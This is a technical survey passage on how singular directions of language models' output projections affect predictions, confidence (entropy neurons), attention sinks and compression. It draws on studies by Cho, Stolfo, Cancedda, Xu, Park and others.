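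Models learn this direction early in training. Cho and colleagues repeated the regression on checkpoints from Pythia's training, using token frequencies from a sample of its training text. The fit was already good when the weights were still far from their final values.

Most coordinates of the output vectors have slopes close to zero in the regression. Cho and colleagues set these coordinates to zero, starting with the smallest slopes, and could remove 30% to 40% of them with little harm. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for the similarity of two collections of text, stayed above 0.80, and the model's average prediction changed little. Removing the coordinates with the largest slopes first did damage immediately. Both tests are lenient. Editing a single token's vector in GPT-2 had left MAUVE at 0.96, so 0.80 allows a noticeable change, and the average prediction would stay the same if a model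 swapped its predictions for two contexts.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Alessandro Stolfo, Ben Wu and colleagues found neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-410M that change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When the model is uncertain, its predictions are closer to the token frequencies. One of these neurons moves the predictions closer to those frequencies by suppressing common tokens, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

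### Confidence and the near-null space

The output projection of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 singular values, which drop almost to zero around the 755th. A vector along the last dozen or so singular directions barely changes any logit directly, yet Stolfo and colleagues found six neurons in the last feed-forward layer that write long vectors almost entirely into these directions. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so neurons with weights this large probably do something useful.

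They work through the final normalization. Suppose a neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the state and √3 times as long. The state's length doubles, so the divisor r doubles too, and every logit falls by half. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the effect is:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| London | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Rome | 9.0% | 18.6% |

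Some neurons make the model less confident without changing how it ranks the possible next tokens. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they raise the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of how spread out it is.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token). They did this once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss but hardly changed the effect of 100 random neurons.

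*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides further evidence from GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without normalization. The same neurons still wrote into the near-null space, but they could no longer regulate confidence through normalization.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 becomes more active when a passage repeats and the model assigns very high probability to the next token. Preventing this increase in activity lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but it prevents a very high loss when the model assigns high probability to a wrong token.

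Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in five model families, including Gemma and Llama 2. But writing into the near-null space doesn't always affect confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined sparse autoencoder features that lie mostly there. Removing some of them changed the entropy a lot, while removing others had almost no effect. Entropy neurons also don't explain every difference in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, although the models' confidence had changed.

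### Dark signals and attention sinks

The weakly amplified directions also matter inside the network, where later layers can read them. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values in Llama 2 models. Cancedda called the model's activity along these directions "dark signals" and expected the signals to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction, but their main function turned out to be different.

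An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to put them somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Models learn to direct this spare attention to an attention sink, usually the marker at the beginning of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one early feed-forward layer writes a vector of very large magnitude at this marker, almost entirely along the dark directions. The vector attracts spare attention from later heads, and the last few layers erase it. Removing the dark directions from the hidden states after that early layer raised the loss sharply.

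Cancedda then swapped the dark components between different texts instead of deleting them. The marker can't attend to anything after it, so its state is the same in every text, and the swap changed every position except the marker. Loss no longer rose sharply. It did again when the dark components were deleted at the marker alone.

Removing other directions increased the loss less. When Cancedda removed 25% of the singular directions after layer 12 but kept the darkest 5%, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. These experiments cover only Llama 2 models without instruction tuning, and attention sinks may form differently in other models. They also measure the effect of the dark directions when many layers follow, not when only the output projection remains.

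### Logit distance and prediction change

Weilun Xu's *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (November 2026) tests these directions at the final hidden state, where no later layer can affect the result. Xu folds the weights of the final normalization into W_U, subtracts the average output vector and keeps the normalization's scale fixed. Xu then divides the singular directions into twenty bands of equal size, ordered from largest to smallest singular value.

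Xu measures a change to the state in two ways. If it changes the logits by Δz, after subtracting any shift common to all tokens, the logit distance is

D = ‖Δz‖²

and the prediction change K is the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one. For small changes, K is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. One can write a variance as a weighted sum over pairs, which gives

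D = (1/|V|) Σ (Δz_s − Δz_t)²

K ≈ ½ Σ p_s p_t (Δz_s − Δz_t)²

Both sums count each pair of tokens once. The logit distance weights all pairs equally, and almost all pairs involve implausible tokens. The prediction change weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few pairs of plausible tokens.

In Xu's example, a model might assign equal probability to "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by the same amount gives D = 2ε² and K ≈ ε²/2. Changing the logits of two implausible tokens in the same way gives the same D, but K is close to zero.

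A vocabulary of four tokens shows how this can make a weakly amplified direction important. Let the final state be (2, 0):

| Token | Output vector | Original logit | After a step of (−1, 0) | After a step of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (3, 0.5) | 6 | 3 | 6.5 |
| glass | (3, −0.5) | 6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| the | (−3, 0) | −6 | −3 | −6 |
| ran | (−3, 0) | −6 | −3 | −6 |

The singular directions are the two coordinate axes, with singular values of 6 and about 0.7. The step along the horizontal axis has a logit distance of 36 but leaves the probability of "cup" at about 50%, with K at 0.002. The step along the vertical axis has a logit distance of 0.5 but raises that probability to 73%, with K at 0.12. The vertical direction has a small singular value because most of the vocabulary doesn't vary along it. The two plausible tokens do, so the step changes the prediction.

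For each band, the consequence spectrum gives the prediction change per unit of logit distance, divided by the same ratio for random directions. A value of 1 means that the band is no more consequential than random directions. A step along direction v_i changes the logits by a multiple of σ_i u_i, where σ_i is the singular value. Xu uses the small-change formula for K here, so σ_i² appears in both K and D and cancels. A high value therefore can't result merely from dividing by a small singular value.

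### Results in ten models

Xu tested seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Each model predicted the token following the first 128 tokens of 1,024 web texts. Xu replaced the state's component in one band of directions with its average over other texts, which removes what is specific to the current text in those directions. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length.

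In all ten models, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did but changed the prediction several times as much. In the consequence spectrum, most bands were within a factor of two of random directions. The ratio rose steeply over the last few bands and was highest in the bottom band in every model, with values between 12 and 38 in one set of measurements.

| Effect across the ten models | Bottom band | Random changes of equal length |
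|---|---|---|
| Texts where the top token changed | 25–48% | 10–29% |
| Loss of accuracy for the top token | 3–20 points | At most 4 points |

The effect of removing the bottom band's component is uneven across texts. In the median text, it raised the loss no more than random changes did, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the average increase. Removing the top band's component raised the loss at least as much in nine of the ten models. It did so by moving the logits a long way, whereas removing the bottom band's had a large effect relative to how far it moved them.

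Xu's explanation is that the leading candidates differ along the bottom band. For the output vectors w_1 and w_2 of the two most probable tokens, the band's contrast share is

‖P(w_1 − w_2)‖² / ‖w_1 − w_2‖²

where P keeps only the components in the band. In the milk example, the vertical direction's share of the contrast between "cup" and "glass" is 100%. A band with 5% of the directions would have a share of 5% if the difference pointed in a random direction. The bottom band's share was several times that for the leading pair, but only about 2% for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

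Frequency explains much of this gap. Pairs that Xu drew in proportion to their average probability had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn evenly. The leading pair's share was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the pairs drawn by average probability, so the candidates in a particular context contribute less to the gap than frequency does. The loss rose more than under random changes only in texts where the leading pair's share exceeded about 5%.

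Xu also copied the bottom-band component from a donor text into a recipient text, choosing donors whose top prediction was the recipient's second choice. In nine models, this closed a median of 15% to 54% more of the gap in log-odds (the difference between the two tokens' logits) than random replacements did. The result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive. Randomly chosen donors produced no such shift, probably because they gave the recipient's candidates almost no probability.

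The pair formula implies that the bottom band should lose its advantage at high temperature. Dividing all logits by a high temperature T before the softmax spreads out the probabilities, so all pairs receive nearly equal weight and the prediction change becomes proportional to the logit distance. At T = 0.5, the bottom band's prediction change was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At T = 8, it was only 0.09 to 0.30 times that of random changes, almost exactly the ratio of the logit distances.

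The practical test was compression. Xu removed 20% of the directions from the output projection without retraining and compared the loss with that after removing random directions:

| Directions removed | Loss compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| Those with the smallest singular values | 0.11 to 1.24 nats higher |
| Those with the smallest estimated prediction change | 0.07 to 0.28 nats lower |

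The two rankings shared at most 27% of the directions they removed. A method that uses how much real states vary along each direction, but not the token probabilities, usually did slightly better still. The mistake is therefore ranking directions by singular value alone, and avoiding it does not require measuring the prediction change.

### Fitting the results together

Cho and colleagues removed over 30% of the output dimensions with little harm, while Xu found that removing 5% could change the top token in up to half of the texts. The studies of weakly amplified directions also give them different functions. Much of the disagreement disappears once one compares what the researchers changed and measured:

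| Study | What they removed | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Coordinates with small regression slopes | Output matrix | Generated text and average predictions |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Variation in single neurons | Last feed-forward layer | Loss, with and without the change in scale |
| Cancedda | Smallest singular directions | Hidden states inside the network | Loss |
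| Xu | What is particular to a text along the smallest singular directions | Final state | Individual predictions and loss |

Deleting a coordinate can remove part of several singular directions. For example, if the singular directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), deleting the first coordinate removes part of both. Cho and colleagues also chose coordinates that are only weakly related to average probability, and their measure of average predictions can miss changes that cancel out across contexts. Their result shows that the output matrix tolerates some deletions, but it doesn't show that the directions with small singular values are dispensable.

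Studies of the smallest singular directions do not always examine the same kind of direction. The near-null directions of GPT-2 have singular values close to zero, whereas the squared singular values in Xu's bottom bands average 31% to 41% of the overall mean. Only the two Qwen3 models had any near-zero directions in that band, and excluding those few raised the band's effect on predictions from 3.5 and 4.1 times the random baseline to 7.7 and 8.5 times. A neuron can thus regulate confidence through directions that hardly affect the logits, while neighbouring directions help to choose between tokens.

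Attention sinks are also compatible with Xu's direct effect, because the two arise at different depths. Cancedda had already found that removing the darkest band after the final layers raised the loss more than removing random directions did. Xu also tested changes of equal length, which showed that the band's larger effect was not due only to the state having a larger component there.

HARP, a 2026 method for detecting false statements by language models, removes the bottom 5% of directions, and its developers reported that the top-ranked tokens mostly kept their places. But when Xu repeated this removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, which may explain why their results differ.

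Xu's results cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, raw web text and code, and positions up to the 128th token. The main pattern held in almost every test on code, at earlier positions and in two instruction-tuned models, though Xu ran those two models without their usual chat format. Changes of equal length may also produce states that never occur in normal use. Xu argues that editing methods that keep changes small could miss important side effects along the bottom band, but didn't test any of these methods. The argument applies only indirectly to AlphaEdit, because its null space belongs to the keys of a feed-forward layer, not to the output projection.

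### The causal inner product

Singular values depend on how we measure length in the space of hidden states. Multiplying every final state by an invertible matrix M and every output vector by the inverse of Mᵀ leaves all the logits unchanged, but it generally changes the lengths of the output vectors, the angles between them, and the singular values. The last linear step alone therefore doesn't determine whether two directions are perpendicular or which is stronger.

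Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose to fix the measure by meaning. A concept in their sense is a contrast such as male and female, or English and French. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change either without changing the other. They look for an inner product that makes such concepts perpendicular, and their concrete choice is

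⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance of the output vectors, with every token counted equally. In terms of the singular directions of the centred output projection, this is

⟨a, b⟩ = |V| Σ (a · v_i)(b · v_i) / σ_i²

Dividing by σ_i² removes the advantage of directions along which the whole vocabulary varies. In the milk example, the difference between "cup" and "glass" is (0, 1), and the difference between the average of these two words and the average of the other two is (6, 0). Their ordinary squared lengths are 1 and 36, but under the causal inner product they are 8 and 4. The measure therefore gives differences among a few tokens much more weight than a ranking by size does.

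But it doesn't identify which changes to a state will alter the prediction. The matching measure for states is Δhᵀ C Δh, which Xu shows is equal to D/|V|. This is the logit distance again, and a step that decides between "cup" and "glass" counts as short under it.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the reported perpendicularity between concepts appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so a small inner product is weak evidence that two concepts are independent. Inner products clearly different from zero may be more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) interprets them as associations that remain between concepts.

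Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, criticize the earlier approach for relying on logit differences. A change can leave the difference between "king" and "King" untouched, yet both may lose probability to other words. They replace C with C_p, the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current prediction. Then

Δhᵀ C_p Δh = variance of the logit changes under p

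which is twice the small-change formula for K. Unlike singular values and the causal inner product, this measure differs from one context to the next.

The usual way to steer the final state towards a concept is to add a probe's direction β to it. Dual steering instead solves C_p Δh = εβ for each small step Δh, which moves the average output vector under the prediction along β. Given a reliable probe, this provably reaches a chosen probe score with the least possible KL divergence from the original prediction.

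In one test, the goal was to make Gemma-3-4B continue "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" with a third-person verb. While ordinary steering was shifting the prediction, it gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When the prediction is nearly certain, C_p contains almost no variation beyond a few tokens, so the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the equation solvable. They tested only the output step and leave the geometry of earlier layers to future work.

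### How training could order the directions

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, offer an account of how singular directions acquire meaning during training. They describe the training text by a matrix with one row per token and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context and 0 otherwise, and they subtract each column's average. The model never computes this matrix, but in their simplified setting, training shapes the output vectors and the context states so that they approximately factor it. With the decomposition UΣVᵀ of this matrix, the output vectors approach

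W_U ∝ U Σ^(1/2) R

where R only rotates the coordinates. The strongest directions of the text matrix thus become the strongest directions of the output projection.

Their small example consists of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", each followed by the name of a plant or an animal. The direction with the largest singular value separates plants from animals, and the next one separates mammals from other animals. Under a simplified loss, they show that the time a model takes to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the model learns broad distinctions first. A two-layer transformer learned in the same order. It separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer groups, such as animals that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

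In ordinary text, single directions rarely have a clear meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore grouped words by whether their components along the strongest five to seven directions were positive or negative. Some groups consisted mainly of past-tense verbs, names, numbers or months. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's output vectors. This helps interpret a ranking of directions by size, since the large singular values correspond to broad categories that the model learns early. It also suggests looking at combinations of directions, because the rank of a single direction doesn't reveal a category.

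The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, whereas GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens. The result about learning speed also depends on a squared-error loss instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. The matrix records which tokens can follow a context but not how often they do. If "cup" and "glass" follow the same contexts, their rows are identical and no singular direction distinguishes them, so the model has to learn the odds between them in another way.

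This gap may explain where Xu's bottom band comes from. In related theoretical models, the part of the output weights that excludes impossible tokens keeps growing during training, while the part that sets the odds between possible tokens stays finite. Xu suggests that the growing part may form the top of the spectrum and the finite part the bottom. In all ten models, the bottom band shifted probability between the two leading candidates more than the top band did, relative to random changes. But Xu didn't find that the top band specializes in excluding implausible tokens, so the data support only the explanation of the bottom band.
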